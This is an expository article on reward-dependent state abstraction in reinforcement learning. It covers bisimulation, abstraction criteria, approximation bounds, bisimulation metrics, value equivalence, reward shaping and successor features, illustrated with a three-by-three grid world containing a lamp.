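# Reward-dependent state abstraction in reinforcement learning

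## State abstraction and how it varies with the reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. A state abstraction sorts the possible situations of an environment, called states, into groups so that an agent can treat all the states in a group alike. Most environments of practical interest have far too many states for an agent to learn about each one separately. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, explain the appeal of abstraction with the example of an Atari video game, where every possible arrangement of pixels on the screen can count as a state. If the grouping is appropriate, an agent learns faster because it can apply what it learns in one state to the whole group.

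Whether a grouping of states is appropriate usually depends on the agent's goal. A self-driving car has to keep track of the road, traffic signals and nearby vehicles, but it can ignore the positions of leaves on the trees. A machine that surveys the health of street trees would have to record the leaves but could ignore the traffic signals. The two machines might correctly group the states of the same street in different ways.

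The leaves are an example from Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, who call any feature of an observation that is irrelevant to the task a "distractor". Their method trains an agent to keep the information it needs to predict its rewards and its own next internal state, and limits how much else it can store. On a set of simulated control tasks with strong visual distractors, the method achieved a higher average return than earlier methods. Because the agent learns what to keep by predicting one reward, a different reward may require it to keep different information.

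### Environments, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function, which assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s;
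- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent arrived there. The reward function r formalizes the everyday idea of a goal. Giving an agent a new goal in the same environment means changing r while keeping the states, actions and transition probabilities the same.

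A small example adapts the "column world" with which Lehnert and colleagues introduce their experiments on carrying abstractions from one task to another. An agent stands on one of nine squares in a three-by-three grid, and a lamp is either on or off, which gives 18 states. The agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and press. The first four move it one square, unless a wall is in the way, in which case it stays where it is. Pressing does not move it. At each step the lamp is on with probability 1/2, independently of the agent's actions and the lamp's earlier states. The agent can see the lamp before it acts.

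Three different goals are possible in this grid, among many others:

- Goal A pays 1 for moving right from the centre column into the right column.
- Goal B pays 1 for moving up from the middle row into the top row.
- Goal C pays 1 for pressing when the lamp is on and −1 for pressing when it is off.

Under each goal, everything else gives a reward of 0. The process never ends, so the agent can return to a reward and collect it again.

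A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect to earn, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 today. The optimal value of a state, written V*(s), is the largest discounted total that any policy can expect from that state onwards. The optimal value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally ever after. Two equations connect them:

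Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

An optimal policy simply picks, in each state, an action with the highest Q*.

Under goal A, an optimal policy is to move back and forth between the centre and right columns, which earns a reward of 1 every second step. With γ = 0.9, each state in the centre column therefore has a value of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. The left and right columns are both one step from the centre, so their states have 0.9 times that value, about 4.74. The two outer columns still differ in Q*, because moving right is worth about 4.74 in the left column but only about 4.26 in the right column, where the agent bumps into the wall and wastes a step. None of these values depends on the row or the lamp.

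### Partitions

A state abstraction assigns each state to exactly one group, so it is a partition of the set of states. Eighteen states have more than 680 billion possible partitions, so abstracting even this small grid requires a criterion for choosing among them.

One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if each of its groups lies wholly inside a group of the other. The finer partition separates every pair of states that the coarser one separates, and possibly more. The finest partition gives each state its own group and abstracts from nothing, while the coarsest puts all the states into a single group. Sorting the 18 states by square gives nine groups of two, since the lamp may be on or off. This is finer than sorting them by column, which gives three groups of six. Many pairs of partitions cannot be ordered this way. For example, sorting by column is neither finer nor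 coarser than sorting by row.

The common refinement of several partitions groups two states together exactly when all of those partitions do. It is the coarsest partition that separates every pair of states separated by at least one of them. For example, the common refinement of the partitions by column and by row is the partition by square.

A coarse partition gives the agent less to learn because it has fewer groups of states. But it may merge states in which the agent should act differently, or in which the same action has different consequences.

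### Bisimulation

Bisimulation is a strict criterion that guards against both dangers. A partition is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

1. The rewards are equal: r(s, a) = r(t, a).
2. For every group G in the partition, the probability that action a leads from s into G equals the probability that it leads from t into G.

The second condition is about groups, so two states may lead to entirely different next states as long as those next states belong to the same groups. Whether two states belong together therefore depends on which other states belong together, a circularity that is harmless.

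Lumping merges the states of a Markov chain, a random process without actions or rewards, so that the merged process is still Markov. Bisimulation extends this older idea to decision processes. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, traces lumping to a 1960 book by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that "model-irrelevance abstractions", another term in the reinforcement learning literature, are exactly the maps that send each state to its group in a bisimulation.

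An environment can have many bisimulations. The partition that merges nothing always qualifies, as Freed and colleagues point out, because every state matches itself. The most useful one is the coarsest. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for finding it, adapted from methods for simplifying automata. The algorithm first groups states whose rewards match for every action. If states in a group differ in their probability of reaching some group under some action, it splits them into smaller groups whose members have the same probability. Each split can reveal differences within other groups, so the algorithm repeats this check until no group needs splitting.

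Dean and Givan proved that exactly one coarsest partition of this kind exists and that their algorithm finds it. They also proved that solving a reduced MDP, with one state for each group, gives an exact solution of the original MDP.

Dean and Givan showed that finding the coarsest bisimulation partition is NP-hard if a planner describes the groups by logical formulas instead of listing their states, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Exact bisimulation also separates two states if a single reward differs by as little as one thousandth. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance called a bisimulation metric. This distance is zero between bisimilar states and stays small if their rewards or transition probabilities change slightly.

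Many agents do not observe the state. A robot with a camera, for example, sees only images and has to infer from them where things are. Freed and colleagues therefore apply the same two conditions to histories, which are the full sequences of observations and actions so far. Two histories belong to the same group if they lead to the same rewards and are equally likely to lead to each group of longer histories.

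*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five criteria for grouping states. Those looser than bisimulation include Q*-irrelevance, which groups states whose actions all have the same optimal values, and π*-irrelevance, which groups states that share an optimal action. Bisimulation gives a finer partition than Q*-irrelevance because, as *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, bisimulation requires both rewards and transitions to match, whereas Q*-irrelevance requires only the values to match.

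### One grid, three goals

Dean and Givan's algorithm is short enough to run by hand on the grid with the lamp. Under goal A, it first groups the states by reward. The six states in the centre column form one group, because moving right there gives a reward of 1. The other twelve form a second group, because no action there gives a reward. The algorithm then splits the second group into the left and right columns, because moving right always leads to the centre from the left column and never does from the right. It separates the two columns even though their states have the same V*.

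That leaves three groups of six states, one for each column, and the algorithm stops. Moving left or right has the same effect on the agent's column from every row, with the lamp on or off, and the other three actions leave the column unchanged. The reduced MDP is a line of three states. An agent can predict the rewards of any plan from the column alone. If it starts in the left column and goes right, up and right again, it will receive rewards of 0, 0 and 1, whichever row it started in and whether the lamp is on or off. Lehnert and colleagues call a grouping with this property reward-predictive.

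Goal B also produces three groups of six, but by row instead of by column. The algorithm first separates the middle row from the other two because its rewards differ. It then separates the top row from the bottom row, because moving up leads to the middle row only from the bottom row.

Under goal C, the rewards divide the states into nine with the lamp on, where pressing gives a reward of 1, and nine with the lamp off, where it gives a reward of −1. The algorithm splits neither group further, because the lamp is on at the next step with probability 1/2 whatever the current state and action, so all states have the same chance of leading into each group. With γ at 0.9, the optimal value is 5.5 when the lamp is on and 4.5 when it is off, wherever the agent is.

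The following table gives the coarsest bisimulation for each goal, and the common refinement for each combination of goals.

| Goals | What the partition records | Number of groups | States in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | column | 3 | 6 |
| B | row | 3 | 6 |
| C | lamp | 2 | 9 |
| A and B | column and row | 9 | 2 |
| A and C | column and lamp | 6 | 3 |
| B and C | row and lamp | 6 | 3 |
| A, B and C | column, row and lamp | 18 | 1 |

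The transition probabilities are the same in every line of the table, and only the reward function changes. With all three goals included, the common refinement is the original set of 18 states, so no states can be merged.

Goals A and B share no distinction, in the sense that the only partition coarser than both of theirs puts all 18 states into a single group. If a question about the state can be answered from the column alone and also from the row alone, its answer must be the same in every state, because every column crosses every row. Some pairs of states, such as the bottom-left and top-right corners, do still fall into different groups under both goals. Goals A and C also share no distinction in this sense, and the same is true of B and C.

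An agent that used the partition for goal A to pursue goal B could not tell the middle row, where moving up earns a reward, from the other two. If it spent equal time in each row, moving up would seem to give a reward of 1 at random, about a third of the time. Lehnert and colleagues describe the same effect in their column world. When an agent merges all nine squares into one group, moving right appears to earn an average reward of 1/3, and the agent cannot predict rewards accurately.

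The reduced MDPs for A and B have the same structure. Each is a line of three states with a reward for one particular step along it, and renaming "right" as "up" and "left" as "down" turns the first into the second. Bisimulation cannot capture this similarity because it compares actions by their labels. A generalisation called an MDP homomorphism can, because it allows differently named actions to correspond. Rosas gives the example of walking, in which advancing the free leg means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted. Agents with goals A and B could therefore plan with the same small model, although they would have to map the grid onto it in different ways.

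In the grid, unlike in most environments, the agent's column, its row and the lamp change independently of one another once the agent has chosen an action, so each common refinement in the table is itself a bisimulation for all the goals concerned. In a different environment, an action might lead from one state to the top-right or bottom-left corner, and from a second state to the top-left or bottom-right corner, with equal probability in each case. The two states would have the same chance of leading to each column and each row, but not to each square. A single partition that is a bisimulation for both goals may then have to be finer than the common refinement.

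### Where the correct grouping comes from

If one environment has several correct groupings of states, what makes a grouping correct, and do agents with different goals have any reason to agree on one? One view is that it depends on the reward, so an agent should separate two states only where its goal requires it. Another is that it depends on the agent's abilities, and that an agent should keep information about whatever it can predict or control because this will be useful for goals it does not yet have. A third is that it depends on the structure of the world, which makes certain groupings so widely useful that capable agents will come to share them, whatever their goals.

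## The view that the reward decides what may be ignored

The argument for letting the reward decide starts from the agent's limited memory, computing time and experience. Every distinction the agent draws uses some of each, and a distinction with no bearing on reward slows learning and planning without improving the agent's behaviour. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) asks that an abstraction still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and shorten planning or learning.

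State abstraction makes the model much smaller even in the grid with the lamp. A full model of the grid's 18 states has 1,620 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Goal A requires only a model of the three columns, which has 45. Ten more lamps that switched on and off at random would raise the number of states to 18,432, but goal A would still require only the three columns.

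An agent can also ignore too much. Echchahed and Castro (2025) note in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too much information slows learning, while too little keeps the agent from reaching an optimal policy. Nasehatul Mustakim and Lucas Lehnert analyse this trade-off in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches an infinite lattice for a hidden goal, and after each step it learns only whether it has moved closer or farther away. The agent can search almost optimally with only eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement.

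Mustakim and Lehnert ask how well such an agent will do when it starts farther from the goal than it ever did in training. With more groups, the agent is less likely to have merged states that require different actions. But for a fixed amount of training, it is also more likely to reach a group it has hardly seen. Under their assumptions, the expected loss therefore falls and then rises as the number of groups increases. In their simulations of the game, an agent that remembered only its last one or two steps chose many more wrong actions than one that remembered four.

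In Dean and Givan's partition-refinement algorithm, the reward determines only the starting groups, which under goal A are the centre column and everything else. Every later split follows from the transition probabilities. Dean and Givan proved that if two states in a group differ in their chance of reaching some group, the coarsest correct partition must separate them. If the reward were the same for every state and action, the algorithm would start with a single group and never split it.

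A variable can therefore matter without appearing in the reward function. One of Dean and Givan's examples has three yes-or-no variables, here called x, y and z, and a reward that depends only on x. When x is false, y affects the chance that x will become true, while z never affects x or y. The algorithm sorts the eight states into three groups: x true, x false with y true, and x false with y false. It always ignores z, and ignores y when x is true.

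### Five criteria, from finest to coarsest

Bisimulation preserves everything about the future that bears on reward, which may be more than an agent needs to act well. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the abstraction methods then in use into five kinds by what each preserves. They restate the list in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, along with results on which kinds are safe to use.

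An agent can use an abstraction for planning or for Q-learning. To plan, it averages its model's rewards and transition probabilities within each group, solves the resulting smaller MDP, and follows the solution in the original environment. Q-learning doesn't require a model. The agent keeps an estimate Q(g, a) for each group g and action a. After taking action a in group g, it moves that estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(g′, b), where r is the reward received, g′ is the group reached, and the maximum is over all actions b.

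| Abstraction | What the states in a group share | Policy from planning | Policy from Q-learning | Groups for goal A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | rewards, and probabilities of reaching each group | optimal | optimal | 3 |
| Qπ-irrelevance | the value of every action under every policy | optimal | optimal | 3 |
| Q*-irrelevance | the optimal value of every action | optimal | optimal | 3 |
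| a*-irrelevance | an optimal action and its value | optimal | optimal, though the estimates may never settle | 3 |
| π*-irrelevance | an optimal action | may be suboptimal | may be suboptimal | 2 |

A partition that meets one of these criteria also meets all those below it in the table. This holds only if "every policy" in the second row means every policy that acts the same way in all the states in a group. A policy for goal A that collected the reward in the top row and stood still everywhere else would give different values to states in the same column, even though those states are bisimilar.

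Terminology varies between papers. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats model irrelevance as stricter than bisimulation, but the two are the same under Zhang, Luo and Baltieri's definitions.

The first four criteria give the same abstraction for Goal A, but a smaller example shows that Q*-irrelevance can be strictly coarser than bisimulation. Two states each have one available action. In the first, the action gives an immediate reward of 0.9, and no further reward follows. In the second, the action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state that gives a reward of 1, with none after that. With γ = 0.9, both states have a Q* of 0.9, so Q*-irrelevance merges them. Bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ. Merging them preserves their value but loses the timing of the reward.

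*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* shows how the looser criteria differ using a grid world in which each state consists of the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The agent never has reason to take this action, but its value still varies with the colour, so a Q*-irrelevance abstraction must keep the colour as well as the coordinates. An a*-irrelevance abstraction needs only the coordinates. A π*-irrelevance abstraction needs only one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone produces a suboptimal policy. Of the five criteria, a*-irrelevance gives the smallest models with which planning is guaranteed to produce an optimal policy.

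Even when every state in a group has the same best action, an agent can choose badly in the states that lead into the group. Suppose a junction has a room on either side. Taking a coin earns 1 in the left room and 0.2 in the right room, and the agent then returns to the junction. Going right also earns 0.1 on the way. The best policy is always to go left, which is worth about 4.74 at the junction when γ is 0.9. Since taking the coin is the best action in both rooms, π*-irrelevance merges them. Both directions then appear to lead to the same place, so going right appears better by 0.1. An agent that always goes right earns only about 1.47.

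Under goal A, π*-irrelevance merges the left and centre columns, because moving right is the best action in both. If the smaller model weights the two columns equally, the merged group's value is about 3.45, well below the true values of 4.74 and 5.26. The merger happens to be harmless here, because the best actions in the smaller model are still to move right from that group and left from the right column, which is the optimal policy.

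### Merging states that are nearly alike

Few states in a realistic environment match exactly on any of these criteria. An exact criterion based on Q* also raises a practical problem, since an agent that already knew Q* would not need an abstraction to find a good policy. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) therefore studied groups of states that are only similar, and proved limits on how much reward an agent can lose by using them.

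In one version, two states may share a group if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent solves the smaller MDP and applies the solution to the original one. From any state, the resulting loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps. First, averaging over states whose Q* values differ by at most ε, now and at every future step, makes the smaller model's values wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Second, the model's value for one action may be too high by that amount and its value for another too low by the same amount, so the action with the highest value in the model may be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, the agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, so another factor of 1/(1 − γ) brings the bound on the total loss to 2ε/(1 − γ)².

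A second version merges states whose rewards, and whose probabilities of reaching each group, differ by at most ε. For an environment with N states, the limit on the loss is then

2ε (1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³.

Abel and colleagues also give limits for two criteria that compare how Q* is distributed over the actions. All four limits fall to zero as ε does, so an agent that ignores only small differences can't lose much.

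The theorem gives a useful limit on the loss only when the differences are small. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy's return can exceed 10 when γ is 0.9, and a limit of 10 or more is uninformative. For similar Q* values, the limit reaches 10 when ε is 0.05. For similar rewards and transitions in an 18-state environment, it reaches 10 when ε is only about 0.0003. Actual losses can be far smaller than the limit. Under goal A, the Q* values of the left and centre columns differ by up to 0.53, which gives a limit of about 105, yet merging those columns does not reduce the agent's return.

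Later work has narrowed this gap. Mustakim and Lehnert weight each error by how often the agent visits the states concerned, instead of assuming the worst error everywhere. Their limit no longer grows in proportion to the number of states and has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ). The loss also depends on how the agent converts a policy for groups back into a policy for individual states. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares a naive way of doing this with a "smart" one, which has better guarantees and performed significantly better on randomly generated MDPs.

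### Distances between states

An approximate abstraction still has to draw a line somewhere, so two nearly identical states can end up in different groups. A bisimulation metric avoids this by giving every pair of states a distance. In the form that Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, use, the distance between states s and t satisfies the equation

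d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a).

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second, W(s, t, a), measures how far apart the next states are likely to be. One can picture the probabilities of the next states from s as piles of sand, and those from t as holes with the same total volume. Moving one unit of sand from a pile at state u to a hole at state v takes d(u, v) units of work, and W is the least total work needed to fill the holes. W is called the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance.

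Because W depends on d, one finds the distances by setting them all to zero and applying the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique solution. Ferns and colleagues also proved that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states.

Under goal A, with γ at 0.9, states in the same column are at distance zero. The left and centre columns are 5.26 apart, and the other two pairs are each 4.74 apart, even though the left and right columns have the same V*. The 5.26 is the total an agent earns from the centre column by alternately moving right and left, starting with right. The same moves earn nothing from the left column, because they take the agent to the centre and back without reaching the right column. The distance is large because it reflects the plan that produces the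 greatest difference between the columns, even if no sensible agent would follow that plan.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) interprets such distances as the outcome of a game. A challenger picks an action meant to expose a difference between the two states, and a matcher pairs up the possible next states to keep the difference small. The standard metric uses the same action in both states, while the looser "lax" bisimulation metric allows the matcher to answer with a different one. This variant is related to MDP homomorphisms, which also match differently named actions.

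The great advantage of a metric is that it changes gradually when the reward does. Suppose that two agents share an environment, and that their reward functions r₁ and r₂ never differ by more than ε. Let d₁ and d₂ be the corresponding metrics, and let D be the largest difference between them over all pairs of states. For any action, the difference in reward between s and t changes by at most 2ε when r₁ replaces r₂, because each of the two rewards can change by ε. The cost of moving the sand changes by at most D, because the price of moving each grain changes by at most D. Taking the largest value over all actions cannot increase these differences. It follows that

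D ≤ 2ε + γD, and therefore D ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

Ferns and colleagues proved a more general result, which also allows the transition probabilities to change.

Suppose that an agent with goal A also receives a reward of 0.001 for moving up from the middle row into the top row. Exact bisimulation now separates states by row as well as column, so the number of groups rises from three to nine. The metric changes by at most 0.02, so states in the same column, which were at distance zero, are now at most 0.02 apart. States in different columns are still more than 4.7 apart. Grouping states less than 0.1 apart would therefore recover the original three columns.

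Ferns and colleagues suggested this kind of clustering in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* and tried it on a five-by-five grid. They compared the Kantorovich distance with a simpler distance that measures how much the probabilities differ but ignores how far apart the next groups are. The simpler distance was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but with a high discount factor it switched abruptly from merging no states to merging them all as the threshold rose. Researchers have since trained neural networks to approximate bisimulation metrics in environments too large for exact computation.

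Continuity answers the objection that, if the reward decides what may be ignored, a trivial change of goal could completely change how an agent divides up the world. But it guarantees agreement only between agents whose goals are already similar. Goals A and B differ by 1 in some of their rewards, so the formula allows distances to change by up to 20, which is no constraint because no distance under either goal can exceed 10. The distance between neighbouring squares in the centre and right columns falls from 4.74 under goal A to zero under goal B.

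### Value equivalence

The same reasoning applies to the models that agents learn. A conventional model is trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, including details that don't affect reward. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should instead learn a model that is accurate only for the calculations it will use in planning.

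The basic calculation is the Bellman update. It takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a provisional value to every state, and it produces a new value for each state s:

(T v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own version of the update. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restates the definition of value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if both give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

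Under goal A, a planner can start with all values at zero and consider only policies that depend on the column. Every function it then computes also depends only on the column. A model that is right about the rewards and the movements between columns therefore gives the same updates as the real grid and leads to the same plan, even if it is badly wrong about everything else. For example, it might have a lamp that never lights and an agent that can never leave its row.

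Each additional policy or function is another test a model must pass, so the set of acceptable models can shrink but never grow. If the planner must also handle a function that is 1 in the top row and 0 elsewhere, the model with the frozen rows fails. Adding a function that is 1 when the lamp is on rules out the model in which the lamp never lights.

If the tests are varied enough, only the true model passes them all. Five policies, each of which always takes one action, are enough to show this in the grid. Under each policy, updating a function that is zero everywhere gives the reward for that action in each state, so the model's rewards must be correct. Updating a function that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere gives the reward plus γ times the probability of moving to that state, so the model's transition probabilities must be correct too. These five policies and 19 functions determine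 the whole environment. How much an agent may leave out of its model therefore depends on how many policies and functions it will need.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that value equivalence explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. Bisimulation and value equivalence both let an agent ignore whatever has no effect on its reward, but value equivalence also specifies which computations the agent must get right.

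### Which reward function is the goal?

So far, "the goal" has meant a particular reward function. But different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal and still give different abstractions. Doubling every reward doubles all the distances in a bisimulation metric but leaves the exact groups unchanged. Other changes to the reward can alter the exact groups, even when the optimal behaviour stays the same.

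One of them is potential-based reward shaping, a technique for giving an agent more frequent guidance. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it goes from s to s′. Over a long series of steps, the extra payments almost all cancel:

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the value of every policy from s₀ falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change. A policy is optimal with the extra rewards if and only if it was optimal without them.

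Suppose the designer gives the top row of the grid a potential of 1 and the other rows 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent with goal A receives an extra 0.9 for moving up into the top row, loses 0.1 for each step it stays there, and loses 1 for leaving. Its best policy is still to move back and forth between the centre and right columns, but the number of bisimulation groups rises from three to nine because the rewards now differ between all three rows as well as between columns.

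Q*-irrelevance has the same problem. Shaping lowers every Q* value in the top row by 1, so an abstraction that preserves these values has to separate the top row from the other two, which raises the number of groups from three to six. Only π*-irrelevance still gives two groups, because it does not require states in a group to have the same values. But it is also the only one of the five criteria under which planning can produce a suboptimal policy.

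Bisimulation metrics help only if the potentials are small. A potential of 0.001 in the top row would change the distances by at most 0.02. A potential of 1,000 would make the optimal values of the top and bottom rows differ by about 1,000. The states in those rows would then be at least about that far apart, even though the agent would still have no reason to behave differently in them.

Shaping can also make a safe abstraction coarser. If the designer sets the potential of each state to its optimal value V*, every state's optimal value in the shaped problem is zero. States with the same best action then also have the same value, so a*-irrelevance becomes as coarse as π*-irrelevance and remains safe for planning. Goal A then needs only two groups. In the two-room example, the agent can merge the rooms and still choose to go left, because the shaped reward for going right is negative. However,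 setting this potential requires knowing V*, which means the designer has already solved the problem.

The discount factor is another source of ambiguity. The state that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and the state that leads to a reward of 1 have the same Q* only because γ is 0.9. If γ were 0.5, their values would be 0.9 and 0.5, and Q*-irrelevance would separate them. Zurek and colleagues point out that researchers often discount for mathematical convenience rather than because earlier rewards matter more. Part of the Q* grouping then reflects a parameter chosen for convenience. The exact bisimulation groups do not depend on γ, but the distances in the metric do. Without discounting, the distances between the columns under goal A would be infinite, because the plan that exposes their difference could collect rewards forever.

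A defender of the view could reply that bisimulation correctly keeps the row, because an agent needs to know which row it is in to predict its shaped rewards. But an agent that only has to act well does not need the row, so for that purpose bisimulation keeps too much. The defender could instead identify the goal with the whole family of reward functions that share the same optimal policies, and choose the one that allows the coarsest safe grouping. This would remove the dependence on shaping, but the example with V* suggests that finding that reward function may be as hard as solving the original problem. The claim that "the reward decides" is therefore incomplete until one specifies whether the agent has to predict its rewards, calculate its values or only choose its actions.

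### Abstractions that depend on the policy

Some abstractions depend on the agent's policy as well as its reward. The standard bisimulation metric considers every action, even those the agent would never choose. Zurek and colleagues describe this as too pessimistic when the aim is to evaluate or improve a particular policy. They review metrics that compare only the average rewards and transitions under one policy. Under goal A, an agent that always moved up would earn nothing from any state, so such a metric would put all 18 states at distance zero from one another.

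Mustakim and Lehnert use a similar idea to obtain much smaller abstractions. Their successor-weighted model reduction weights errors about rewards and transitions by how often a policy visits the states concerned. Their example is an infinitely long chain of positions with a reward at the left end. The value of a position depends on its distance from the reward, so a grouping by Q* generally has to keep the positions separate. If the agent always moves left, the successor-weighted criterion allows just two groups, one for the rewarding position and one for everything else. The agent steps from the large group to the reward rarely enough that the error is acceptable under the criterion.

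An agent that always moves right never reaches the reward. For that policy, merging the entire chain into a single state also satisfies the definition, because this abstraction correctly predicts that the agent will earn nothing. The environment and the reward function are the same in both cases.

Mustakim and Lehnert's guarantee does not cover the mistake this invites, because it limits the agent's loss only if the abstraction is accurate both for the states the agent's own policy visits and for those an optimal policy would visit. An optimal policy in the chain goes left and reaches the reward, so a model that predicts no reward anywhere fails this condition. But an agent that has only ever moved right cannot check the condition from its own experience. It would first have to find the reward, and its rewards so far do not indicate which distinctions would help it do so.

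## The view that an agent should keep whatever it can predict or control

An agent that builds its representation from rewards can learn only from the rewards it has met. If its goal changes, it may already have discarded information the new goal requires, as an agent that sorts the grid by column has discarded the row. On the second view, the agent should therefore study its environment before it receives any reward or goal. It then needs another reason to keep a distinction. The distinction might help it predict what will happen, or it might relate to what the agent can control.

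### Causal states

Grouping histories by prediction is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In a process that emits one symbol at a time, two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. A fair coin has a single causal state because past tosses don't change the odds of the next one. A process that repeats every seven steps has seven causal states.

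*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives the less obvious example of a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict this string, because the current run of 1s may have started before them. Yet the string needs only two causal states. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be 1.

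*Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) explains that causal states retain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Any other grouping that does so is at least as fine, so causal states are the unique coarsest grouping of this kind. An agent can update its causal state from the previous one and the latest symbol, without storing the history. Most important here, a theorem of David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick implies that the causal state is enough to make the best predictions under any scoring rule. Decisional states, a coarser relative, do depend on the choice of scoring rule.

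An agent's actions also affect what it sees, so the definition has to include them as inputs. Two histories of actions and observations belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions. Barnett and Crutchfield call the resulting model an ε-transducer. It predicts how the environment will respond to each action, but not which actions the agent will choose.

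In the grid with the lamp, this definition gives nine groups, one for each square. The square determines where every move leads. The lamp's present state does not help predict its next state, so histories that differ only in the lamp's present state lead to the same predictions. But goal C gives a reward of 1 for pressing when the lamp is on and −1 for pressing when it is off, so it depends on the lamp's present state. Blackwell and Girshick's theorem does not apply here, because it covers scores that depend on future observations, and the reward for pressing now depends on the present observation.

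The agent would keep the lamp's state if the designer included the reward in what the agent must predict. It would also do so if the lamp tended to stay on or off for several steps, because the lamp's current state would then help predict its next one. But by that second criterion, the agent would also have to track everything else that changes slowly, even if no goal required it.

### Turning predictions into policies

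A good representation of the environment does not by itself tell an agent what to do when a reward arrives. One way to prepare is to store predictions in a form that makes values easy to calculate. For a fixed policy π, let M(s, a; s′, a′) be the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take action a′ in state s′ if it starts with action a in state s and then follows π. This table is a version of the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The value of the policy under any reward function is

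Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a; s′, a′) r(s′, a′), where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′.

Suppose an agent starts in the centre column of the grid and alternates between moving right and moving left, with γ = 0.9. After discounting, it expects to move right about 5.26 times and left about 4.74 times, so the policy is worth about 5.26 under goal A. If the reward changed to 2 for moving left out of the right column, the agent could immediately calculate the policy's new value, 9.47, but it would not know whether another policy was better.

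Successor features replace the full table with a short list of features, φ₁ to φ_d, each of which assigns a number to every state and action. For a given policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of those totals. An agent with several stored policies can then use generalized policy improvement. In each state, it calculates the value of taking each action and then following each stored policy, and it chooses the action with the highest value.

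Generalized policy improvement can produce better behaviour than any stored policy. Suppose the features are the rewards of goals A, B and C, and the agent stores the best policies for A and B. Goal B gives a reward of 1 for moving up from the middle row. If a new goal adds the rewards of A and B together, each stored policy earns about 5.26 from the centre square. With generalized policy improvement, the agent moves up and then right, collecting two rewards in a row and then one every second step. This earns about 5.74, the most any policy can earn.

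Other rewards do not fit the features at all. Suppose the agent earns 1 for pressing in the top-left corner, whether the lamp is on or off. If every state and action counts equally, this reward has no correlation with any of the three features, so the best-fitting weights are all zero and the agent acts as if it had no goal.

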